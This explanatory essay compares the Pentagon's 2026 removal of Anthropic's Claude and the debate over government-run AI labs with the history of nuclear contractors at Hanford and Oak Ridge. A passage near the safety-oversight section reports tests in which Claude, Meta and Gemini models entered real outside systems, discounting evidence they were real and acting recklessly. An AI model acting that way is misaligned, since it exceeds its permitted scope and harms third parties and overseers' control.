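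Roger Hibbs, who had led Union Carbide's operation, resigned when it ended, but the director of the Oak Ridge laboratory stayed on under the new company. Postma wrote in *State of the Laboratory-1983* that a year earlier the change might have looked like an "enormous, time-consuming, even ominous task".

The plants' records stayed too, but they could not fully replace the people who wrote them. In 1983, while Union Carbide was preparing to leave, a newspaper's request led to the release of a formerly classified memo about mercury losses at Y-12 in the 1950s and early 1960s. Wilcox led a team of 20 employees to work out what had happened. They gathered the project's records from every division and tracked down and interviewed the surviving participants. A new operator would have inherited the files, but it would have found fewer participants to interview as the years passed.

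A change of operator also let the government add requirements. According to *Breaking through the commercialization barriers with Oak Ridge technologies*, the Department of Energy asked every bidder in 1983 how it would help move the laboratory's inventions into commercial use. Martin Marietta promised to take responsibility for getting companies to adopt them. The government also kept its power over the plants, and in 1985 it announced that it would shut down K-25, the uranium plant where Union Carbide had started during the war.

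Sometimes the government could not find a successor in time. The Oak Ridge laboratory had no contractor from January 1947 through February 1948, according to Y-12's site history. Monsanto's contract had ended, and scientists associated with the University of Chicago had failed to assemble a management team. The laboratory and its reactor were still there when Union Carbide took over as contractor.

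### Removing Claude

Anthropic did not resign, but during negotiations over its two usage limits, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that he also promised a smooth transition in a public statement if the Pentagon dropped the company.

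The government still demanded Anthropic's help while phasing out its product. President Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had just called the product a security risk but kept using it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

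The Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude at first. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) describes Claude as already widely embedded in military systems. When the ban began, Gemini and ChatGPT were available on unclassified systems, and xAI had only recently agreed to put Grok on classified ones. Sources told Axios that Grok might not be an equal substitute.

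Hegseth's six-month deadline, which would have ended on August 27, slipped by about a month. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days, or by September 2. On April 2 she sent an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) noted an important change in the second memo, where Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, possibly because a federal judge had temporarily blocked one of the designations in late March.

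Davies's first memo gave priority to systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. It also allowed exemptions beyond the six months, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Contracting officers had 30 days to notify defense contractors, who had to certify by the deadline that they had complied.

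Some contractors had trouble finding out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude. Open-source code that originally came from Anthropic is also hard to trace. One person quoted in The Star expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Orders moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own on May 21, and in July its research laboratory gave contractors until August 1 to report any use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them.

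The known harm is mostly lost time. Parameter, a news site that drew partly on Reuters, reported that some staff had gone back to processing data by hand in Excel. Military software developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that getting replacements certified for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months.

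For the Maven targeting and intelligence system, that estimate was much too long. On September 10 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent reports that Michael expected to finish the remaining 10 percent of the classified work by the end of September. Palantir's software probably made the change easier, because officials used Claude through it and the Pentagon could replace the model while keeping the rest of the system. Palantir had also been working with OpenAI's models since 2024.

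Michael had predicted a smooth exit because the Pentagon used several models, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*. By September he was saying the department had made a mistake by relying on only one. He may have been comparing a plan with what the Pentagon had installed on its classified networks.

People may not use a new model well as soon as the work moves to it. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon policy adviser, studies how people come to trust machines too much. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she worries that this risk will rise slightly during the change, since people who have learned to look for Claude's mistakes may miss the different ones its replacement makes. The heaviest users have the most to relearn because they built their own workflows around Claude.

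### A working copy without its makers

The government's own orders set the deadline for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but the technology would have allowed it to continue after September. Anthropic could not shut down the copies on Pentagon systems, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that they do not degrade on their own. With enough computers, such a copy can run indefinitely.

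But a frozen copy falls behind as competitors release better models. Training its successor takes data, methods, researchers and a lot of computing power, none of which comes with the weights. A customer with the right skills and permission could train the old model further on its own data, but that would not produce Anthropic's next model. Even with an open model such as Llama, the Pentagon depends on some company to build a better one.

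Which companies can replace a contractor depends partly on whether its workers stay behind. When General Electric left Hanford, the equipment and many of the people who knew how to run the reactors stayed, so a newcomer could take the job. In 1964 eight firms offered to run the reactors and make their fuel, even though DuPont and General Electric were the only American companies that had run plutonium plants. When an AI firm leaves, its researchers normally go with it.

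The Pentagon also made agreements with eight companies in May 2026 for classified networks, but none of them could take over Claude. Each had to supply its own products or services, and only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were known for training the most capable models. That left the Pentagon with about three alternatives to Anthropic for work that needs such a model.

The Pentagon moved about 90 percent of the classified work to three other suppliers in a little over six months, much faster than the Commission replaced General Electric or the Department of Energy replaced Union Carbide. Changing AI suppliers can be quick when a competitor already has a finished model of similar quality. If no competitor has one, the government must accept a worse model or the supplier's terms, because it owns no plant that it could hand over to another contractor.

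### The government's interest in Mythos

Anthropic's next model was a test of how well the government could do without the company. On April 7, 2026, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

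According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Anthropic's model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. MeriTalk noted in April that Anthropic could still work with agencies outside the Pentagon. That includes NASA, a civilian agency, but not the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon.

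The White House did not settle on a clear policy. Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in June that agency technology leaders did not know how they were supposed to get access to Mythos (*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic began restoring access for selected organizations with the government's permission (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). The government could evidently influence who used the model even though it did not own it.

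The Pentagon still kept Anthropic out. Curi (2026) reported on September 3, in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, that the administration did not entirely agree about the company. An appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The California court thought the talks about Mythos were hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government could reply that using a model to look for security flaws is less risky than building it into a targeting system. Officials were still interested in an Anthropic model while the Pentagon was removing Claude. This suggests that Anthropic's later models were not easy to do without, even though the Pentagon succeeded in replacing Claude. It does not prove that no other model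 could do the job, since an agency looking for flaws has reason to use every good tool it can get.

Similarly, four years after DuPont left Hanford, the Commission needed the company's engineers again and had to persuade it to build Savannah River. In the meantime, though, General Electric had kept Hanford's reactors producing plutonium.

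## Accidents, liability and safety oversight

General Electric and Union Carbide left contaminated ground and water when they gave up the nuclear plants, and the government paid for the damage. Almost from the start, it had agreed to cover its contractors' losses. No AI firm is publicly known to have a similar promise, and the courts have not settled what a firm owes if its model causes harm in military use.

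### How the government took on the risk

The Army agreed in 1942 to hold DuPont harmless for its work at Hanford. The 1946 Act did not deal with liability, because the government owned every plant and in effect insured itself. In 1954 Congress let the Commission put "hold harmless" clauses in its contracts for running its own plants. But companies that owned reactors under license had to agree that the government would owe nothing for damage caused by the nuclear material they leased from it.

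Companies hoping to build nuclear power stations worried about liability for accidents. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurance company owned. According to Mazuzan and Walker, American insurers formed three pools and offered about $60 million of coverage per reactor. They had never offered any other industry more than $15 million.

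The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the government to cover all damages beyond what private insurers would cover, since nobody could estimate the cost of a catastrophe. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, thought Congress would refuse to accept unlimited liability. He settled on a $500 million limit, which James Ramey, then on the staff of the joint committee and later a commissioner, had suggested. Ramey had no hard evidence for the figure and chose it because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. The Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large plant could do up to $900 million in property damage.

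Representative Chet Holifield objected that the plan would let private industry take undue risks with public safety. He argued that Congress should not gamble with the lives of people living near a reactor if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover it. Congress passed the plan in 1957 as the Price-Anderson Act.

The act also let the Commission indemnify its own contractors by agreeing to pay what they owed to people injured in a nuclear accident. This protection can extend beyond the companies that ran the plants. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Broadly Interprets Indemnity Provisions in the Price Anderson Act* (2025) describes a company that bought radioactive material from a Commission contractor and later settled injury claims over it. An appeals court let the company seek repayment from the government, although the company had never signed a government contract for that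 work.

### A Commission that judged its own plants

A Columbia University study in 1956 described the Commission's role under the law as "sponsor, participant, regulator, guardian and mediator". Privately owned reactors needed a license, but at the weapons plants the Commission both set the production targets and decided how much risk was acceptable in meeting them.

When the Atomic Energy Commission was split in 1975, civilian reactors got a separate regulator, but the weapons plants stayed under the agency that ran them. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review the plants' safety, though the board can only make recommendations.

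### Iodine at Hanford

Hanford's workers irradiated uranium in reactors and then dissolved it to extract the plutonium. The dissolving step released radioactive iodine-131 into the air. The iodine settled on pastures, cows ate the grass, and people who drank the milk took the iodine into their thyroid glands.

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so the plant could have reduced the releases by storing the uranium longer before dissolving it. An extra 40 days would have removed about 97 percent of the iodine, but it would also have delayed plutonium production. General Electric asked the Commission for longer storage times, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008). The Commission refused, and the company kept to the government's schedule.

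The worst releases came before the Commission took over. A later federal study estimated that 88 percent of the iodine escaped between 1944 and 1946, mostly while DuPont was running the plant for the Army. Better production methods had reduced emissions by the 1950s.

The public learned of the releases about 40 years later, in the mid-1980s, when the Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in eastern Washington, and two activist groups obtained documents through the Freedom of Information Act. In 1990 a $27 million government study concluded that the releases had put people at risk of thyroid disease, and thousands sued DuPont, General Electric and later operators. The companies' lawyers counted as many as 5,000 claimants and the plaintiffs' side about 3,550, according to Exchange Monitor.

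The companies argued that they were immune because they had followed government orders. The Ninth Circuit rejected this defense. Congress had passed Price-Anderson partly to compensate victims, and the government had already agreed to pay the companies' liabilities, so immunity would have saved the government money at the victims' expense. Addicott (1997) had made much the same argument a decade earlier in *Double Indemnity for Operators of Nuclear Facilities*.

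The companies also argued that they had kept within the limits set by the project's scientists. The court replied that those limits were internal guidelines without the force of law. It held that making plutonium was abnormally dangerous, so the companies were liable for any harm it caused, however careful they had been.

The claimants still had to prove that Hanford's radiation had caused their illnesses. Studies had linked thyroid disease to doses of at least 100 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and none of the six people whose cases went to trial in 2005 had received more than that. The jury awarded $227,508 to one person with thyroid cancer and $317,251 to another. The other four lost, one of them after a second trial, but the Ninth Circuit later reversed three of those losses because of errors involving evidence. The litigation ended years later, with confidential settlements for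 some of the remaining claimants.

Taxpayers paid both the jury awards and the companies' legal fees. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE* (2008) explains that the department had to reimburse the companies for their legal costs and any damages, and had the right to direct their defense. According to The Spokesman-Review, the government spent more than $60 million defending the companies, about 110 times the jury's two awards combined. The total paid in settlements is not public.

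This arrangement gave the companies little reason to settle or limit legal costs. In the 1990s The Spokesman-Review found that one law firm had assigned 44 lawyers to General Electric's defense, with little supervision from the department.

The sums were much larger at Rocky Flats, the Colorado weapons plant that Dow and later Rockwell operated. Neighbors sued over plutonium on their land, and in 2008 a court entered a judgment of about $926 million. That included $200 million in punitive damages, but the Energy Department said it had to indemnify the two companies, so the public would have paid those damages too. The companies appealed, and the case ended in a $375 million settlement in 2016.

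### Mercury at Oak Ridge

In the early 1950s the Commission urgently needed lithium-6, a form of lithium used in hydrogen bombs. Union Carbide separated it at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge with a process that required more than 24 million pounds of mercury. The mercury ran at high pressure through pumps, pipes and valves, which often leaked. An early process that washed the mercury with nitric acid sent much of it into East Fork Poplar Creek, which flows through the town.

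Estimates of the losses have changed several times. Wilcox, who led Union Carbide's 1983 inquiry, says 238,000 pounds were released into the creek. ChemRisk's *Mercury Releases from Lithium Enrichment at the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant* (1999), a study for the state of Tennessee, used more complete records and raised the figure to about 280,000 pounds. It also found that another 73,000 pounds had gone into the air. That was 43 percent more than Union Carbide had estimated, partly because the company had underestimated the airflow through a key building.

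Those figures do not include mercury that soaked into the ground or disappeared from the inventory. According to GAO's *Mercury Cleanup at Oak Ridge*, the Energy Department now estimates that more than 700,000 pounds reached the environment in all and that another 1.3 million pounds are unaccounted for.

The company knew that mercury was dangerous. Wilcox reports that its staff took hundreds of thousands of air samples, tested workers' urine and routinely measured mercury in the creek. The company also installed large fans to protect the workers, but these blew the vapor outdoors. Wilcox adds in the company's defense that scientists learned only around 1970 that bacteria turn mercury in water into methylmercury, which builds up in fish and can poison people who eat them.

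A House committee reprimanded the Energy Department in November 1983 after a newspaper's records request exposed the mercury losses at Oak Ridge, according to EBSCO's *Mercury releases in Oak Ridge, Tennessee*.

Union Carbide left the following year, and the government has been cleaning up since the mid-1980s. Four huge contaminated buildings still have to be demolished. GAO reports that the remaining work will cost at least $3.2 billion and last until 2043. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the department oversees more than $500 billion in cleanup work at nuclear sites nationwide.

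### Did repaying costs make the plants safer?

Ramey argued that because the Commission repaid its contractors' costs, they had "no incentive to cut corners on safety". The record at Hanford partly supports this. DuPont worked there for a fee of one dollar, and the Ninth Circuit says General Electric also agreed to make no profit. General Electric asked for a safer procedure, which it could do without losing money.

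Ramey's argument left out the possibility that the Commission itself might compromise safety. Repaying costs removed the company's financial reason to take risks, but the Commission still wanted plutonium quickly and had the final decision.

The indemnities also weakened the contractors' financial reason to be careful, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will usually spend money to prevent it. The Commission's contractors gained nothing by neglecting safety, but they had little money to lose if their neighbors became ill. They still had reputations to protect, though for decades secrecy made that a weak incentive too.

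Mercury releases from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge can be roughly compared with those of companies working for profit. Wilcox says that dozens of American plants, mostly chemical works, were releasing at least as much mercury as Y-12, though into larger rivers. If so, Y-12 was no worse than much of private industry, but not clearly better. Ramey wrote in the 1960s, when the public knew almost nothing about the releases at either site, so few readers could have challenged his claim.

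### When a military AI model causes harm

Suppose an AI model wrongly identifies an American unit as an enemy force, and an officer relying on it orders a strike. Soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service, so the survivors might sue the companies that supplied the model and the software around it.

An AI supplier's contract with the Pentagon can cap what the company owes the government, just as AI firms' commercial terms commonly cap what they owe other customers. But injured soldiers would not have signed that contract, so it would not normally prevent them from suing.

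The firm would face much less financial risk if the government agreed to pay such claims. Federal agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress has not provided. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets the Pentagon make an exception for "unusually hazardous" or nuclear risks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would consider a language model unusually hazardous. Without an indemnity, a firm working under a fixed-amount agreement would probably have to pay its own legal costs, whereas the Commission's operators could charge theirs to the government.

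The firm could also try the defense that failed in the Hanford case. The Supreme Court established the modern form of that defense in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its copilot drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, against the water pressure. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of.

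An AI firm might have trouble meeting the first condition. The Court said the defense would not apply if the government had ordered stock helicopters by model number, because the government would not have chosen the hatch's design. A general-purpose AI model is similar, since the developer trained it for everyone and the Pentagon did not specify its weights. The Pentagon tests new versions before installing them, but a court might not regard a test as approval of a particular design.

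The defense would be stronger for a model adapted to military requirements, as OpenAI planned to do for Anduril's counter-drone systems. If the Pentagon ordered a model that rarely refused requests, and the model helped someone do harm that an ordinary version would have refused to help with, the firm could say that it had followed the government's specification.

Showing that a language model met its specifications would be harder than showing that a hatch did. An engineer can measure the hatch, but the model may answer the same question differently on different days. If a contract set an acceptable error rate, the parties could still argue over whether one fatal mistake fell within it.

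The duty to warn gives firms a reason to be frank about their models' weaknesses. If the Pentagon had ignored Anthropic's warning about using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, the warning would have helped the company in court. It might also have helped anyone injured, by showing that the company knew of the danger when it supplied the model.

No court appears to have decided whether the *Boyle* defense protects the developer of a general-purpose AI model. Courts have also disagreed about how far contractors share the military's own immunity for harm in combat, which matters to foreign civilians injured in a strike. Courts may never clearly answer these questions, because the government can withhold classified evidence. As at Hanford, injured people would have to prove what caused their injuries, and a model's mistake might be only one step between the first piece of intelligence and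 an officer's order.

Price-Anderson dealt with some of these problems for nuclear accidents by giving victims a route to compensation and contractors a government indemnity. Congress could pass a similar law for military AI, but Holifield's objection would apply to it too. A firm that knew the government would pay for its mistakes would have less reason to prevent them, unless the law also required strong safeguards.

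### Who checks the AI firms

The leading AI firms publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. Outsiders can judge a company against these documents, while Hanford's neighbors had no such standard to use. But each firm writes its own framework, runs or arranges most of the tests and can revise the rules, as several firms did with their limits on military use.

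State laws have begun to make parts of this system compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

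None of these laws puts a state in charge of military AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a developer need not plan for harm from a lawful military operation. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all place their duties on the company that develops the model. The Constitution prevents states from regulating the armed forces directly. Nobody has tested whether a state could demand a report about an accident on a classified network. The firm might not know about the accident, and if it did, federal secrecy law might forbid it to tell the state.

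The Pentagon therefore has a double role like the Commission's, as both the judge of whether a model is safe enough to use and the customer that wants to use it. It differs from the Commission in that it does not make the models itself and can compare several suppliers. But a commander who needs an answer quickly may be as impatient with safety checks as the Commission was with longer cooling times.

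Several incidents in 2026 show that the public still depends on companies to report their own failures. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

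Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). British government testers reported a separate case involving Claude, which shows the value of having outsiders run some of the tests.

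Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force at the time, and it probably did not require Anthropic to report its four cases. The law's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Anthropic published its findings anyway, and the public learned of them far sooner than it had learned about Hanford or Oak Ridge.

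These tests affected outside companies, which could have noticed the intrusions and complained. If a model behaved the same way on a classified network, the Pentagon might be the only organization able to see it.

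## Could AI firms become operators of government-owned facilities?

Under an operating contract for AI, the government would own the models and the computers, and a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would supply the staff and management. No frontier AI firm works for the government on these terms. People have proposed something similar since at least 2023. AI models already run inside some of the Commission's old laboratories, but under very different arrangements.

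### Calls for public ownership

Charles Jennings, a former technology executive, called in a 2023 Politico essay for nationalizing AI on the model of the Atomic Energy Commission. *To whom does the world belong* (2024) explains the comparison. The federal government was the "owner, not operator" of the nuclear weapons program. It contracted out most of the work, but the Commission controlled the core and "had all the leverage". President Truman had also put this power in an agency fairly well insulated from daily politics.

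Both claims are too strong. The Commission relied on DuPont and General Electric for expertise it did not have, and Truman overruled most of the commissioners when they opposed the hydrogen bomb.

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, attacked the Commission model in an article for The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He argued that the Commission put weapons ahead of cheap electricity and that its environmental record discredited nuclear power. The claim about electricity is the weaker one, since the Commission paid for the Shippingport power reactor when private industry would not. The contamination at Hanford and Oak Ridge supports the other claim.

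Erwin also blamed the Pentagon for delaying the internet by up to 17 years, because it let only its own contractors use ARPANET, an early computer network. But Erwin counted from 1966, when the Pentagon began developing ARPANET, so the 17 years include the time it took to invent the network.

Some of the proposals from 2026 focus more on money and political power than on who would run the laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for a takeover if investors abandon the two firms, so that their models could serve democratic values instead of profit. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize AI companies without bailing out their owners.

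Trump administration officials have also held preliminary talks with AI companies about federal stakes or a share of the profits. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. But a shareholder does not own the company's equipment. Even if the government held half the shares, with voting rights and a share of the profits, the firm would still own its weights and make its own contracts.

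The nearest thing to an operating contract came up in a debate over public computing. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argued that the government should build its own AI capacity and regulate private AI somewhat like a public utility. Lockwood (2024) replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the Department of Energy already hires organizations, such as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge, to run its laboratories, and that these organizations have worked with computer makers for decades. This system has produced some of the world's fastest supercomputers but no leading language model.

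The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory for the Department of Commerce. It would be a federally funded research center, which works for the government but can compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary agency can. The laboratory would give the department technical expertise, a much smaller task than training frontier models.

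### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to take charge whether or not anyone campaigned for it. In 2024, *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. He thought superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would soon follow and become the most powerful weapon in the world.

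Aschenbrenner thought the Pentagon's relationship with the AI firms might resemble the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the firms, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. He did not expect the researchers to become federal employees. He expected the firms to agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

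Aschenbrenner acknowledged that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one. The plan therefore gives companies more control over the finished weapon than the Commission did.

The main argument for the plan is security. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar finding by the research organization RAND that stopping such a theft may be impossible without government help. But the government can help guard a company's data center without owning it, so the argument supports government protection more than public ownership.

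By May 2026, little of the political part of the forecast had come true. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found no merger of the firms, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act to create such a project. Most of the technical predictions Dubach checked, however, were holding up. The forecast's deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance of a government-led project. They assumed that by 2035 someone in the United States would build an AI system that speeds up research on AI methods tenfold. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model. On average, the participants gave such a project a 34 percent chance,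 divided among five forms it could take.

| Form of project | What it means | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | One firm agrees to build the system in its own laboratory | 9% |
| Government laboratory | A single government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalization | A private project moves to a government laboratory partway through | 4% |
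| Legal compulsion | The government forces one firm to build the system | 3% |

The Commission's model falls mostly under "government laboratory", because the workshop defined that category to include laboratories that the government owns and a private body runs, such as Livermore. Four participants thought government laboratories were too far behind industry in computing power and talent to catch up in time. Nationalization or a consortium might also end in an operating contract, but the two government-laboratory forms together account for only 8 of the 34 percentage points.

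These numbers are rough. The participants' average range of uncertainty on the main question was 11 to 61 percent, and they barely changed their minds after three hours of discussion. The ranking is more informative than the exact numbers. The participants thought the government would prefer to draw on several companies without choosing a winner, and would turn to coercion mainly after a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

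### Control without ownership

A government can also direct a company without owning it, which some analysts call soft nationalization. Officials might start by monitoring a laboratory's work, then impose security rules, limit whom it can sell to and eventually demand a say in management. On this account, the government adds measures as its fears grow and stops once it has the control it wants. It has good reason to avoid ownership, because seizing some of the country's most valuable companies would bring years of litigation and could damage the industry it was trying to use.

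According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, an export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time. The Commission had controlled who received plutonium because it owned the plutonium. Export rules gave the White House a similar power over models that a private company owned.

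Soft nationalization is also cheaper for the government than an operating contract. A government that controls an AI firm through directives can leave the firm and its investors with the costs and liability that the Commission accepted. Officials can therefore impose controls easily and have less reason to ask whether each one is worth its cost.

### AI at the Commission's old sites

The Department of Energy inherited the Commission's laboratories and now wants AI firms to work with them. A 2025 law gave it $150 million to bring the laboratories and industry together to build AI models for science, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The laboratories can offer decades of scientific data and supercomputers that simulate nuclear reactions and aging weapons materials in great detail. AI developers are running short of good data from the internet,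 so they might learn things from these simulations that they could not learn elsewhere.

At Los Alamos, scientists run OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer for national security research. The government owns the machine and a contractor runs the laboratory, but OpenAI developed the models with private money. This is nearly the reverse of an operating contract, under which an AI firm would run a facility the government owns.

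CSIS worries that such partnerships give hackers more ways to break in. A spy who entered a shared system to steal commercial AI secrets might also find information about nuclear weapons, and the government might mistake the theft for preparation to attack its nuclear forces. The Commission reduced this danger by keeping nuclear work on closed sites, which would be harder with partners that also serve the public.

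In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission by executive order to combine data and computers from the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories into one AI platform for science. The order called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the Hamiltonian Journal objects that the mission is a scientific platform for government laboratories and has no way to bring in the scale of private AI development.

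The Department of Energy is also offering companies its land. In July 2025 it chose four sites for private data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. It again described the effort as "the next Manhattan Project". According to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), one of the two places under consideration at Oak Ridge was the East Tennessee Technology Park, where Union Carbide's K-25 plant once stood. At Paducah, where Union Carbide also enriched uranium, the department offered up to 700 acres, according to slides from the National Academies.

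The terms at Savannah River have changed a lot since 1950, when the Commission hired DuPont to build and run reactors there that the government would own. On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose Amentum, a large government services contractor, to negotiate a lease at the site for a one-gigawatt AI data center with its own power supply (NNSA, 2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Under the new plan, private companies supply the data center and everything in it on land provided by the government.

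As a landlord, the government would have some power over an AI firm, because it could write security rules into the lease or refuse to renew it. But it would not own the models that ran there, and an ordinary commercial lease would not let it decide what they were used for. The firm could also remove its weights within hours.

### What a conversion would require

To turn a frontier AI laboratory into a government-owned facility like Hanford, the government would first have to acquire the model weights. It could buy the whole company, which in Anthropic's case would have cost about $380 billion at the start of 2026, roughly 13 times what the Commission spent on a year's operations in today's money. If it seized the company instead, the Constitution would still require fair compensation, and the two sides would probably spend years in court over the amount.

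A copy of the weights would cost less, but it would not give the government exclusive possession, as taking title to plutonium gave the Commission. The AI firm would still have the original, and the government could not easily prove that the firm had deleted every other copy. For many military purposes, the government wouldn't need exclusive possession. Under the forecasting workshop's definition of a government-led project, for example, the contractor could keep a copy as long as the government could use its own as it wished.

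The government would also need computers, many of which belong to the cloud companies rather than the AI firms. Brookings expects five of the largest technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, about 24 times the Commission's yearly operating costs in today's money. A single military facility would need only a fraction of that amount. Officials could also give a favored laboratory priority for chips and electricity, or seize an operating data center.

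New equipment might not be secure enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese intelligence could sabotage the components of a national AI project, and that moving their production to the United States would take years. AI firms depend on factories in Taiwan for their most important machines. The Commission had no such dependence, though it did buy ordinary pipes and valves on the open market.

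The next problem is separating military work from consumer work. General Electric could keep Hanford apart from its commercial factories because a plutonium reactor and a light bulb have almost nothing in common. A military AI model and a public chatbot, however, may come from the same training run. If the government reimbursed the firm's costs, its auditors would have to decide how much of that run to charge to the government, and the government and the firm would have to agree on who owned the public version.

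The easiest arrangement would be to divide the work after the main training run. The firm would train a general model with its own money and license a copy to the government. Its cleared employees would then adapt and run that copy in a government-owned data center. This would be an operating contract, but only for the last stage of the work, and the government would still have to get its next model from a private company.

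The facility would then have to keep its staff. The Commission reviewed its contractors' salaries above $25,000, which is at least $250,000 in today's money. jhallard, who has a few years' experience at a frontier laboratory, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that Meta offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars. A contract that repaid costs could cover such salaries, but members of Congress would have to defend them to voters. Clearance rules would still exclude most foreign researchers, however high the salaries.

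Finally, the government would have to keep paying for new models. A plutonium plant needed repairs and improvements, but plutonium made in 1950 was still useful in 1960. According to jhallard, a seized model is no longer among the best within a quarter, and within a year it risks falling behind models that skilled hobbyists can run.

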